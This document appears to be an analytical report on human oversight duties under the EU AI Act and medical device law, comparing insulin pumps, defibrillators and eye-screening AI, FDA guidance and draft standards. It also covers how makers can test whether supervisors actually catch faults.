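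A fixed ratio of advisers to cars would be a poor remedy, because one adviser for 43 cars may be more than enough on a quiet night but far too few in a power cut. A better rule would require the operator to show how long the last car would wait if every car in a city requested help at once, and where the cars would stand in the meantime. San Francisco's fire service would have had good reason to request this information before December 2025.

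## Oversight of medical devices by patients and clinicians

Someone who wears an automated insulin pump is responsible for overseeing it day and night, usually alone and including the roughly one-third of the time they are asleep, whereas Waymo's remote advisers are trained for the job and work in shifts.

### Who oversees a device at home

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a system "to the deployer" in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do so. A patient at home is not a deployer, so there may be nobody to assign oversight.

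The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, defines a "user" as any health professional or lay person who uses a device, which is broader than the AI Act's "deployer". The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of answers for manufacturers that the EU's AI Board also endorsed, warns that the two terms are not the same. Its answers on human oversight mention health professionals and institutions but not patients.

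One solution is to treat the diabetes clinic as the deployer, which is plausible if the clinic supplies the pump, sets its limits and reviews its data. But a nurse who looks at the data every three months cannot stop the pump at short notice. Another reading is that paragraph 4 has no effect where there is no deployer, which would leave the most isolated overseers with the least help.

Paragraph 1 offers a better answer, because its general duty to make effective oversight possible does not mention a deployer. The manufacturer therefore has to design for whoever is present. It also has to build more of the oversight into the device, because a patient has no employer to set staffing levels or run drills.

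The MDR supports this reading. Annex I requires manufacturers to take account of the skills and means available to lay users, and to reduce the risk that they misread a result. Where appropriate, the device must also let lay users check that it will work as intended and warn them if it has failed to give a valid result. These duties already apply, whereas Article 14 does not yet bind device makers.

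### How the two laws apply together

The Medical Device Coordination Group says the MDR and the AI Act apply simultaneously and complement each other. The MDR covers the safety and performance of the whole device, and the AI Act adds requirements for risks specific to AI. One set of technical documentation can cover both laws. The group's guidance dates from June 2025, before the Omnibus, and is not binding.

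A device's class under the MDR determines whether its AI is high-risk, not the other way round. AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk because a notified body has to assess them, which most class I devices do not require. The MDR puts closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators in class III, the highest, and diagnostic software is usually in class IIa or above. A device that a hospital makes for its own patients needs no notified body, so its AI is not high-risk on this basis, even if it does the same job as a commercial product.

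Notified bodies check the technical documentation of only a sample of a manufacturer's class IIa and IIb devices, and the Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that this sampling also applies to high-risk AI. A notified body could therefore certify a range of diagnostic products without reading how people are meant to oversee each one. Under the European Union's Omnibus, notified bodies that already assess medical devices may also check the AI requirements if their competence to do so has been assessed, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

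The guidance treats human oversight as one way to reduce risk but gives priority to safe design, as machinery law does. It also acknowledges that intervention can be harmful. In its example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, the software should not let a person intervene in critical parts of the operation if that would leave the patient at risk. This further supports the view that Article 14 does not require an override at every moment.

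### The proposal to take devices out of the AI Act

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, an overview by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, explains that the Commission would then have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting further device rules. This duty is closer to the weak clause for aviation than to the one for machinery. It does not guarantee that the requirements will end up in the MDR's own Annex I, although Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD expects them to, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

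The Omnibus negotiators rejected the move in May 2026. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into sector law, but the Council's preference for parallel duties prevailed. Gleiss Lutz concluded that the broad exemption would not go ahead.

That conclusion looks premature, because a separate bill would reform device law. The bill's full title, given in the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*, still refers to the "list of Union harmonisation legislation", which is in Annex I of the AI Act. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's text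 largely keeps the Commission's proposal.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, responded that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the complaint suggests that some form of exemption survived the committee. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned in March of fragmentation and inconsistent standards across sectors, and argued that legal uncertainty can itself delay the use of AI in healthcare. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, a pump maker should plan for Article 14 to apply from 2 August 2028.

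### Three devices compared

| | Automated insulin pump | Defibrillator for public use | Eye-screening AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The patient or a carer | Whoever is nearby | The clinic that uses it |
| Time available | Minutes if glucose is falling, hours if insulin stops | Seconds | Usually weeks or months |
| Safe state | A preset background dose, or a short pause if glucose is low | No shock, while someone continues chest compressions | No result, and referral to a specialist |
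| Works offline | Insulin delivery; automatic control too, if the model runs on the pump | Everything needed for treatment | Photography; analysis only if the model runs locally |

The AI Act covers these devices only if their software meets its definition of an AI system, which excludes software that merely follows rules written by people. Many defibrillators and some pump controllers may therefore fall outside the Act, though they raise the same oversight problems as the devices it covers.

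### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, so they have to take it. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose, a controller predicts where the level is heading and adjusts the dose, and a pump delivers it. Later readings show the effect, but this feedback is slow because a dose keeps working for several hours. In most systems the patient still has to enter meals.

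The automation helps control glucose. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) followed 168 people in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. The share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% among those with an automated system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a life-threatening result of too little insulin.

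Dose limits are the main form of oversight in advance. They reduce the harm from a wrong reading even if nobody notices the error. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the patient is at the target of 110 mg/dL, but a faulty sensor shows 210. A full correction would be two units, enough to push the true level towards 10, which could kill the patient. Tandem's Control-IQ system gives only 60% of a calculated automatic correction, and no more than one correction an hour. Here it would give 1.2 units, bringing the level to about 50, which is still dangerous but much easier to treat.

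Alarms are meant to deal with the remaining risk. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, an alarm at 70 mg/dL sounds eight minutes before the level reaches 54, a common threshold for serious hypoglycaemia. Sugar takes roughly 15 minutes to work, and if the patient needs another five to wake up and find some, the alarm would have to sound at 94. That is a normal level, so a fixed alarm there would go off most nights. Manufacturers therefore also use predictive alarms, which sound earlier but are sometimes wrong.

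Too many alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. Sleep makes this worse. Buckingham, Block and colleagues (2005), in *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor*, observed 20 children and teenagers overnight in a research centre. They woke to 29% of individual alarms and 66% of alarm events, counting a run of alarms as one event. The sensor was an early model, but a newer one would not change how deeply teenagers sleep.

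Patients can also respond by giving up the automation. In *Real-World Hybrid Closed-Loop Discontinuation*, Berget, Messer and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people who started on Medtronic's 670G, the first commercial hybrid closed-loop system. Within six months, 28 of them (30%) had stopped using the automatic mode, and the number of alarms was among the main reasons. Later systems need less attention, so this rate should not be applied to them.

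A better approach is for the pump to act first. In *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes*, Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues (2014) tested a pump that paused insulin when it predicted low glucose, without needing anyone to wake up. Glucose fell to 60 mg/dL or below on 21% of nights with the feature and 33% without it.

Pausing insulin delivery is safe only for a short time, because ketoacidosis can develop within hours. When the sensor fails, the usual fallback is a background dose that the patient or clinic programmed earlier. That dose may be out of date if the controller has been adjusting delivery for a year, so the clinic should review it regularly. In manual mode, the patient also needs a finger-prick meter, spare insulin and the ability to calculate a dose, a skill that fades without practice.

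The effect of a failed phone link depends on where the model runs. In Tandem's system it runs on the pump, and in Insulet's Omnipod 5 it runs on the disposable pod that holds the insulin, so automatic control continues without a phone. CamAPS FX runs on the phone, so if the phone's battery dies, the pump returns to its programmed dose.

A phone can also cause problems while it is connected to the medical device. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app for its insulin pump because the app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the battery until the pump shut down early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths. In February 2025 the agency warned that patients were missing critical glucose alerts because of phone settings, operating system updates or newly connected headphones. A manufacturer that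 relies on phone alerts needs a second alarm on the pump.

Some faults produce no useful alarm. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings, and reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths potentially linked to the problem. Someone who trusts such a reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, and an automated pump would withhold insulin. The patient can override the pump but has no reason to if they trust the reading. Only an independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test, would reveal the error, so the device should prompt for one when readings look implausible.

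### A defibrillator's button

An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether an electric shock could help. With a semi-automatic model, a bystander has to press a button to deliver the shock. A fully automatic model tells everyone to stand clear, counts down and delivers the shock automatically.

A semi-automatic defibrillator nominally has a human in the loop, the arrangement that Spain's AESIA usually recommends for high-risk uses, because a bystander must press a button to deliver the shock. The bystander can check whether anybody is touching the patient, which the device cannot detect well, but not the diagnosis, because they cannot interpret a heart rhythm and typically see only an instruction to press.

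Survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for each minute without a shock or chest compressions, so taking five seconds to find the shock button on a semi-automatic defibrillator lowers it by less than one percentage point. If a bystander panics and never presses the button, the patient loses the whole benefit of the shock. The choice between semi-automatic and fully automatic models depends on whether this happens more often than a fully automatic device shocks someone who has not moved away.

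There is little evidence comparing semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators. Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues (2005) tested both types with untrained nursing students, who made fewer safety errors with the fully automatic one. The students used the devices on manikins, so they weren't under the stress of treating a dying person.

People also introduce errors in real emergencies. In *Automated External Defibrillator and Operator Performance in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) examined 1,114 recordings from the Netherlands. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times, and 44 of these recommendations were wrong. Operators caused 28 of the errors and the devices caused 15. Operators can disturb the signal by touching or moving the patient, for example. Clear voice prompts during the analysis may therefore prevent more wrong shocks than a button pressed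 afterwards.

The deployer is also hard to identify here. A railway station that hangs a defibrillator on the wall arguably uses it under its own authority, but it cannot assign a trained overseer because it doesn't know who will be passing when the device is needed. Article 26 therefore makes little sense for such a device. The station can still keep the battery charged and the pads in date. A network connection helps with this by reporting failed self-tests, but the defibrillator can deliver treatment without one.

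### Eye screening without a reader

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to detect this damage without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either referral to a specialist or another test in 12 months.

The decision rested on the *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites. Measured against expert grading of more detailed images, the system detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It could produce a result for 96.1% of patients.

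Other systems have done worse outside their own trials. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on images from almost 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a system will work with its own cameras and patients just because a similar product passed a trial.

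The strongest recent evidence concerns access. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 people whose AI result was abnormal, only 16 then saw a specialist. The other nine would benefit from a correct result only if someone at the clinic followed it up.

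Specialists review only the system's positive results. If a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom an assumed 100 have the disease, and the system is as accurate as it was in the pivotal trial, it will refer 87 people correctly and 84 unnecessarily. A specialist will correct the unnecessary referrals. The system will also clear 829 people, including 13 who have the disease. Nobody looks at the images of the people it clears, and a patient with no symptoms has no reason to object.

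Oversight of this device has to focus on the system rather than each result. The clinic could have a specialist read a random sample of the images that the system cleared. A sample of 100 would contain only one or two missed cases on average, so the specialist would have to read several hundred to measure the miss rate with any confidence. Sampling would not protect most of the 13 missed patients, but it could show that a new camera had doubled their number. The clinic also needs someone with the authority to suspend the system. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, has accepted liability for the system's errors, so it also has a reason to look for them.

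Having specialists read every image would catch more missed cases, but it would bring back the shortage of specialists that the system was meant to relieve. It might also work poorly, because clinicians who read scans with AI have shown automation bias. A delay of a few weeks rarely harms a patient at this stage, so the law could reasonably require careful sampling of images, even though it could not reasonably require a live check of an insulin dose.

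Running a model offline mainly reduces waiting. When Google tested a cloud-based system in Thailand, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that 21% of 1,838 images were not good enough for it to grade. At one clinic, a two-hour internet failure cut the number of people screened from 200 to 100. Running the model locally avoids such failures. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested an offline system on a smartphone in Mumbai, and it detected all 15 cases that needed referral. With so few cases, however, the true detection rate could be as low as 78%.

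### What the FDA expects

US law has no general counterpart to Article 14. The FDA sets requirements for each type of device. Its rules for insulin pumps that take commands from a separate controller, for example, require safe treatment to continue when communication fails and when it returns. This resembles the Machinery Regulation's rule on interrupted connections, but the FDA specifies which function must continue.

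US law also treats patients and clinicians differently, evidently because Congress did not want to rely on patients to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation, but only if it serves health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients or analyses medical images does not qualify.

The FDA gives its most detailed advice on labelling and user interfaces in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency wants the labelling to explain that the device uses AI, what the AI does, what data it needs, how well it performs and where it is known to fail. It suggests presenting this in a "model card", a short standard summary. It treats labelling as part of the user interface, along with screens, controls and alarms, and wants manufacturers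 to show that the intended users, including patients and carers for a home device, can find and understand the information.

Article 13 of the AI Act also covers instructions for use, but it addresses them to deployers. Home patients depend on the MDR for readable instructions, so the American draft is clearer about the people who need them most.

For changes to the model, the FDA uses a "predetermined change control plan", which Congress put on a legal footing in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

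- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they might affect one another.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. For example, an eye-screening company might plan to support another camera, provided that sensitivity stays above 85% on 1,000 new images (both figures are assumed). If the updated model reaches only 83%, the company must not release it under the plan.

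A planned change can pass its tests and still confuse the person overseeing the device. If an update makes an insulin pump correct high glucose sooner, a patient who also corrects by hand may end up with too much insulin. The FDA recommends that the labelling disclose that there is a plan for such changes and that manufacturers tell users what has changed. For a pump, manufacturers should do this before the new version starts dosing and describe what the patient will notice.

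The AI Act contains a similar idea for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment. In June 2025, the details for medical devices were still missing, and the Medical Device Coordination Group expected future EU guidance to build on work by an international forum of device regulators. For now, the American rules give manufacturers a much clearer procedure.

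### Whether patients should be the overseers

Relying on patients to oversee automated insulin pumps is justified partly because the pumps reduce their work, even if they add alarms. Without automation, people with type 1 diabetes have to work out every dose themselves. Patients also know things that no remote clinician does, such as that they are about to go for a run or have left half their dinner. And they have a stronger claim to make the final decision than any supervisor of a truck does, because the pump acts on their own body.

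Patients cannot always oversee their own devices. Low glucose causes confusion and eventually unconsciousness, which leaves the patient unable to respond. Young children and people with dementia cannot oversee a device at all, and their carers have to sleep. Machinery law requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, but patients have to monitor their devices continuously. Green's concern about blame also applies, because if the manual requires patients to respond to every alarm, the manufacturer can blame a patient who slept through one.

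Overseeing a device is harder for patients who have less money or don't share a language with their clinicians. A patient with a recent phone, a partner at home and a diabetes nurse who speaks their language can oversee the device far better than a patient without them. Trials tend to recruit people who can manage the device and then train them, so the results may overstate how well patient oversight works.

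Patients should have the authority to pause, override or switch off a device they wear. The arguments about knowledge and autonomy strongly support that authority, but they do not justify a manufacturer relying on patients to use it in time. The risk assessment for an insulin pump should assume a patient who sleeps for eight hours and responds to nothing. A sensor fault, a dead phone or a falling glucose level should each end safely without any action by the patient.

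If the tube that carries insulin from a pump is blocked or comes loose, the pump has no other way to deliver it, and eight hours without insulin can be enough for ketoacidosis to begin. If this happens at night, somebody has to wake up and change the tube. The manufacturer can make the alarm louder and forward it to a relative, but forwarding needs a network, and some patients live alone. Their clinic should discuss the remaining risk with them before they choose the pump.

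The patient at the eye clinic has no such choice, because someone who is told their eyes are fine cannot oversee anything. The AI Act's right to an explanation won't help, since it covers only the uses listed in Annex III. EU data protection law may give more protection, because it lets people ask for human intervention in some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. It is unsettled whether a negative screening result counts as such a decision. Clinics could avoid the question by telling patients that no person has looked at their images and offering a specialist's examination to anyone who wants one.

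## Proving before sale that oversight works

An insulin pump's manufacturer may assume that an alarm will wake the patient, and the yard truck's manufacturer may assume that a supervisor will notice a truck heading for a closed aisle. Under the AI Act, a provider has to support such assumptions before sale in its technical documentation, the file that authorities and notified bodies use to check compliance. The truck's manufacturer will face equivalent duties only through the delegated acts for machinery.

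### What the file must contain

Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's design requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, and several items bear on oversight:

- an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output;
- a description of the user interface, and the instructions for use;
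- the system's capabilities, limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes;
- the testing procedures, the metrics, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- a description of the risk management system;
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied, or the solutions it used instead.

The first item requires an assessment, so a description such as "a supervisor can stop the truck remotely" is not enough. The truck maker would also have to explain which hazards leave the supervisor enough time to stop the truck, how often supervisors stop it before it reaches those hazards, and how the maker knows this.

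Article 9, on risk management, is the strongest legal basis for testing whether oversight works. Paragraph 6 requires tests to ensure that the system complies with all the design requirements, which include Article 14. Under paragraph 8, the provider must test before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. Together, these paragraphs arguably require a provider to set a pass mark for oversight and test against it.

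The Act does not require people to take part in the test, so a provider could argue that it only has to test the stop button. That is reasonable if the risk assessment does not rely on the supervisor to prevent accidents. If it does, testing only the button leaves out the supervisor's response, which is the part most likely to fail.

The European Union made some of this testing easier in the Omnibus. Under the new Article 60a, member states may let makers of Section B products, such as the truck, run real-world tests to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15. The maker and the authority must first agree on a test plan. Lawmakers carried over most of the safeguards that apply to other real-world tests, but left out the condition that people can effectively reverse the system's decisions, which a moving truck could hardly meet.

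Smaller firms may present the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Omnibus extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. The Commission must create the form but has no deadline for doing so, and notified bodies must accept it. The form reduces paperwork, but a firm with 40 employees still needs evidence that oversight works if its truck depends on a supervisor's attention.

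### Who checks the file

| Product | Who checks the oversight evidence before sale |
|---|---|
| Insulin pump | A notified body, as part of the medical device assessment |
| Section A product whose own law allows standards-based self-assessment | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements of both laws and it applies them; otherwise a notified body |
| Water-network controller | The provider |
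| Truck detector that keeps learning | A notified body, under machinery law |
| Person detector sold separately | The manufacturer, if it fully applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |

The last two rows assume that the delegated acts for machinery add the oversight requirements to what the manufacturer or notified body already checks.

For Section A products, Annex VII of the AI Act allows a notified body to demand further evidence or tests. It could therefore tell a pump maker to test whether sleeping patients respond to the alarm. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. The amended Article 43(3) also makes the provider's quality management system part of the assessment, so auditors can examine how the company plans its tests and deals with bad results.

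Nobody outside the company has to read the water controller's file before sale, although an authority can request it later. The company itself sets the pass mark, runs the test and judges the result. A water utility would be wise to make the test report a condition of purchase.

### The draft standards

The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The drafters originally covered oversight, logging and transparency in one document (ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025), but have since split it into three (Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from Luxembourg's government). The part on oversight is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector (StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*).

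Germany's standards body published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes several topics that matter for fast devices:

| Topic in the draft | Why it matters for the truck |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | A pedestrian three metres ahead leaves the supervisor 0.3 seconds |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Nobody can review an emergency stop before it happens |
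| Overload and conflict | One supervisor may have several trucks asking for help |
| Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring | The maker has to choose between these or combine them |
| Limitations on residual risk | The maker may want to leave some risks to the yard operator |
| Testing for automation bias | Supervisors may accept the truck's own assessment |
| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition | Each is a separate function with its own requirements |

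The clause on infeasible intervention suggests the drafters accept that some systems act too fast for a person to intervene, which fits the reading of Article 14 as a duty to supervise rather than approve. The clause on automation bias could be demanding or very weak, because a provider might "test" for the bias by running trained overseers through a shift with hidden faults, or by asking a colleague to review the screen design.

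The standard will probably miss its target date. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed the enquiry vote could skip the final vote. ETUC reports that some of the experts involved had concerns about these measures.

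The enquiry on the quality management standard closed on 22 January 2026, and the standard reached the Official Journal nearly nine months later. At roughly the same pace, the oversight standard would reach the Journal around the end of June 2027. That would leave the water controller's provider about five months before its duties start, and the pump maker about 13 months.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It calls for a written test plan in the risk management file and mentions usability studies as one possible kind of real-world test. For human oversight, it still refers to Part 1 of the framework, which now covers only logging, so the drafters will have to correct the reference.

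The draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comments until 16 February 2026. It extends TS 8200, the specification on controllability, and covers human control and monitoring (ISO/IEC). As guidance, it can help a truck maker design a console but gives an assessor few firm requirements to check. It would give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

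### What presumption of conformity would prove

Once the Commission cites the finished oversight standard, a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts the pump's oversight will then have to explain what is wrong, whereas without the standard the provider has to justify its own solution from the start. The presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses, and an annex matches these to articles of the Act.

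This legal advantage is valuable, especially for a small firm, but it would be weak evidence of how well people oversee the system. Suppose the standard requires a provider to consider automation bias, choose countermeasures and record them. A truck maker could do all three, and its trucks' supervisors could still overlook half of the faults. The provider's compliance also doesn't guarantee that the yard will assign each supervisor six trucks rather than 15.

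Under Article 82 of the Act, if an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk, it can require the company to deal with that risk. A presumption of conformity would be better evidence of safety if the standard behind it required a test with real overseers and a justified pass mark.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues place checklists at one end of a scale and experiments that measure how many faults overseers catch at the other. Checklists are cheap, and two auditors will usually give the same answers. But Langer and colleagues see no natural point at which to stop adding items. A list could cover the overseer's eyesight, the length of each watch, the brightness of the room and the number of trucks. Even a very long list would only record conditions that are supposed to make oversight work.

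The current literature strongly favours checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements to verification methods, which it divides into controls (checks on processes and safeguards) and tests (measurements of how the system behaves). Five of its seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. One of these controls is to assess whether operators "are able to supervise the AI system and intervene when necessary", which is hard to establish without observing operators as they try to do so.

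The obvious objection to experiments is their cost. If 24 supervisors each work one eight-hour shift in a simulator, the test takes 192 hours. At an assumed €150 an hour for the participant, the researcher and the equipment, the test costs about €29,000, plus the cost of building the simulator. A company that sells hundreds of trucks a year could easily afford this, but one that sells three could not. Langer and colleagues add that companies would need staff who know how to run such studies, and might have to repeat the studies after software updates or changes of personnel.

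It is harder to show that oversight will work in conditions that weren't tested. Supervisors who do well in a dry, well-lit yard may do badly in snow, and results for trucks are of little use in predicting oversight of hiring software, which requires ethical judgement more than stamina. The truck maker can partly address this by limiting use to the conditions it tested. If it tested six trucks per supervisor in daylight, the instructions should allow six trucks per supervisor in daylight, and any use beyond that should require more evidence.

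The third objection is that nobody has set a threshold. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a provider could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. For physical dangers, though, a provider can derive a threshold from its risk assessment. Suppose slow faults would cause one serious collision every 10 years in a typical yard if nobody intervened, and the provider's criterion allows at most one every 20 years. Supervisors then have to prevent at least half of these collisions. The acceptable rate is still a value judgement, but the provider has to make it openly and before seeing the results. This approach works less well for fairness, where people disagree about what counts as an error.

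Whether to run an experiment should depend on how much the risk assessment relies on the supervisor. Langer and colleagues suggest running one only when a checklist gives no clear answer, but that is too narrow, because every answer on a checklist can be a clear "yes" even when the supervisor misses most faults. The truck maker should use a checklist first, since there is no point in testing supervisors who have no working stop button. It then needs an experiment for the slow hazards it expects supervisors to catch, but not for sudden hazards, where it doesn't rely on them.

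### How medical device makers test people

Medical device makers already run tests of this general kind. Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, the maker first specifies who will use the device, where and for what, then identifies the situations in which a mistake could cause harm. It runs informal "formative" evaluations during design to find weaknesses, and a final "summative" evaluation to gather evidence that people can use the finished interface safely.

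The FDA is more specific in its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The test should cover every critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm. Participants should represent the real users, work with the final design under realistic conditions, and get no help. They should receive only the training that real users would get, with a gap before the test so they have time to forget some of it. Afterwards, the researchers ask participants about each error and near miss to find its cause.

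The agency recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both adults and children would need at least 30 people. The number comes from research on finding design problems. When Laura Faulkner (2003) drew random groups of 15 from 60 people who had tried a program, every group had run into at least 90% of the program's known usability problems.

A truck maker could adopt most of this process, but an ordinary usability session lasts an hour or two, and participants expect each task. It tests whether they can find the stop button and understand an alert, but not whether they would notice a silent fault after six hours. Testing the pump has a similar problem, since a patient who responds correctly to an alarm in a test room may sleep through it at home.

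### A full test for the yard truck

The following design is hypothetical, like the truck's figures. It measures how well supervisors catch slow hazards that the truck does not report.

The maker recruits 24 people who resemble the supervisors that yards employ, including some with little experience and some who work nights. It excludes the engineers who built the console because they know what its faults look like. Participants get the training described in the instructions for use and start the test a week later.

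Each person supervises six simulated trucks for an eight-hour shift, with the breaks that the instructions recommend. As in the earlier example, each truck sends two help requests an hour, so handling requests takes up about 40% of the supervisor's time. Leaving those requests out would make detection look much better than it will be in a yard.

The researchers hide three to nine faults in each shift, with an average of six. One truck heads for a closed aisle, another drives on with a dirty lens, and a third reports the wrong position. Participants know that faults may occur, because they must give informed consent, but not how many or when. The number varies so that they cannot assume the faults are over after the sixth. The shift also includes odd but harmless events, such as a truck waiting for a bird.

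Six dangerous faults in one shift are still far more than a decent fleet should produce, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The maker should therefore expect supervisors to catch a smaller share of faults in service than in the test.

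The researchers also cut the wireless link without warning, for a fraction of a second, for several seconds and for ten minutes. Some cuts coincide with a hidden fault, so the supervisor's stop command never arrives. The truck's watchdog timer should slow it after 0.5 seconds and stop it after 2. They also record whether supervisors notice a frozen picture and check the area before restarting a truck.

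| Measure | How to calculate it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of hidden faults where the supervisor stopped the right truck before it reached the hazard | Counting stops that came too late |
| Response time | Time from the first visible sign to the press of the button, as a median and for the slowest 5% | Ignoring the faults that nobody noticed |
| Wrong interventions | Needless stops, stops of the wrong truck and unsafe restarts per shift | Leaving out harmless events that look suspicious |
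| Harm avoided | Collisions with nobody at the console, minus collisions with a supervisor | Ignoring collisions that an intervention caused |

A simulator makes the last comparison possible. After each shift, the researchers replay every fault from the moment it began, with nobody at the console and the truck's own safety functions still working. Suppose the 24 shifts contain 144 faults and 90 of the replays end in a collision. Suppose also that 54 collisions occurred with supervisors present, including four caused by needless stops. Supervision then reduced collisions by 36, or 40%.

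The researchers can replay the same faults with the trucks limited to 1 m/s and nobody watching. If that produced only 30 collisions, the speed limit would protect people better than the supervisor does, and the maker should start with the speed limit.

A simulator may also be inaccurate, for instance by showing cleaner video than a real camera would, so the maker should repeat some of the faults on a closed site with a real truck and a dummy, mainly to check the delays and stopping distances.

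Finally, the maker should write down the pass mark and the method of analysis before the first shift. Otherwise it could repeat the test until the design passed. If an inadequate design has a 5% chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts raise the chance of at least one pass to 23%. Annex IV requires all test reports, which guards against this if the maker includes the reports of failed tests.

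### What small samples prove

Suppose 15 supervisors have to find and press the stop button, and all of them succeed. The true failure rate might still be well above zero, because 15 people could all succeed by luck. If a share p of all supervisors would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all succeed is (1 − p) to the power n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

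highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People tested, none of whom failed | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Even if all 15 people in a test stop the truck, nearly one supervisor in five could therefore still be unable to do so. The American recommendation can still be right, since its purpose is to find design problems. A problem that affects 20% of users has a 96% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, while one that affects 5% has a 54% chance, so the test is much better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones.

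A good design is more likely to fail a larger test if every participant must succeed. If the true failure rate is 2%, well under a 5% limit, the chance that 59 people all succeed is only 30%. The manufacturer can allow for one failure, but must decide this in advance and test 93 people to support the same claim.

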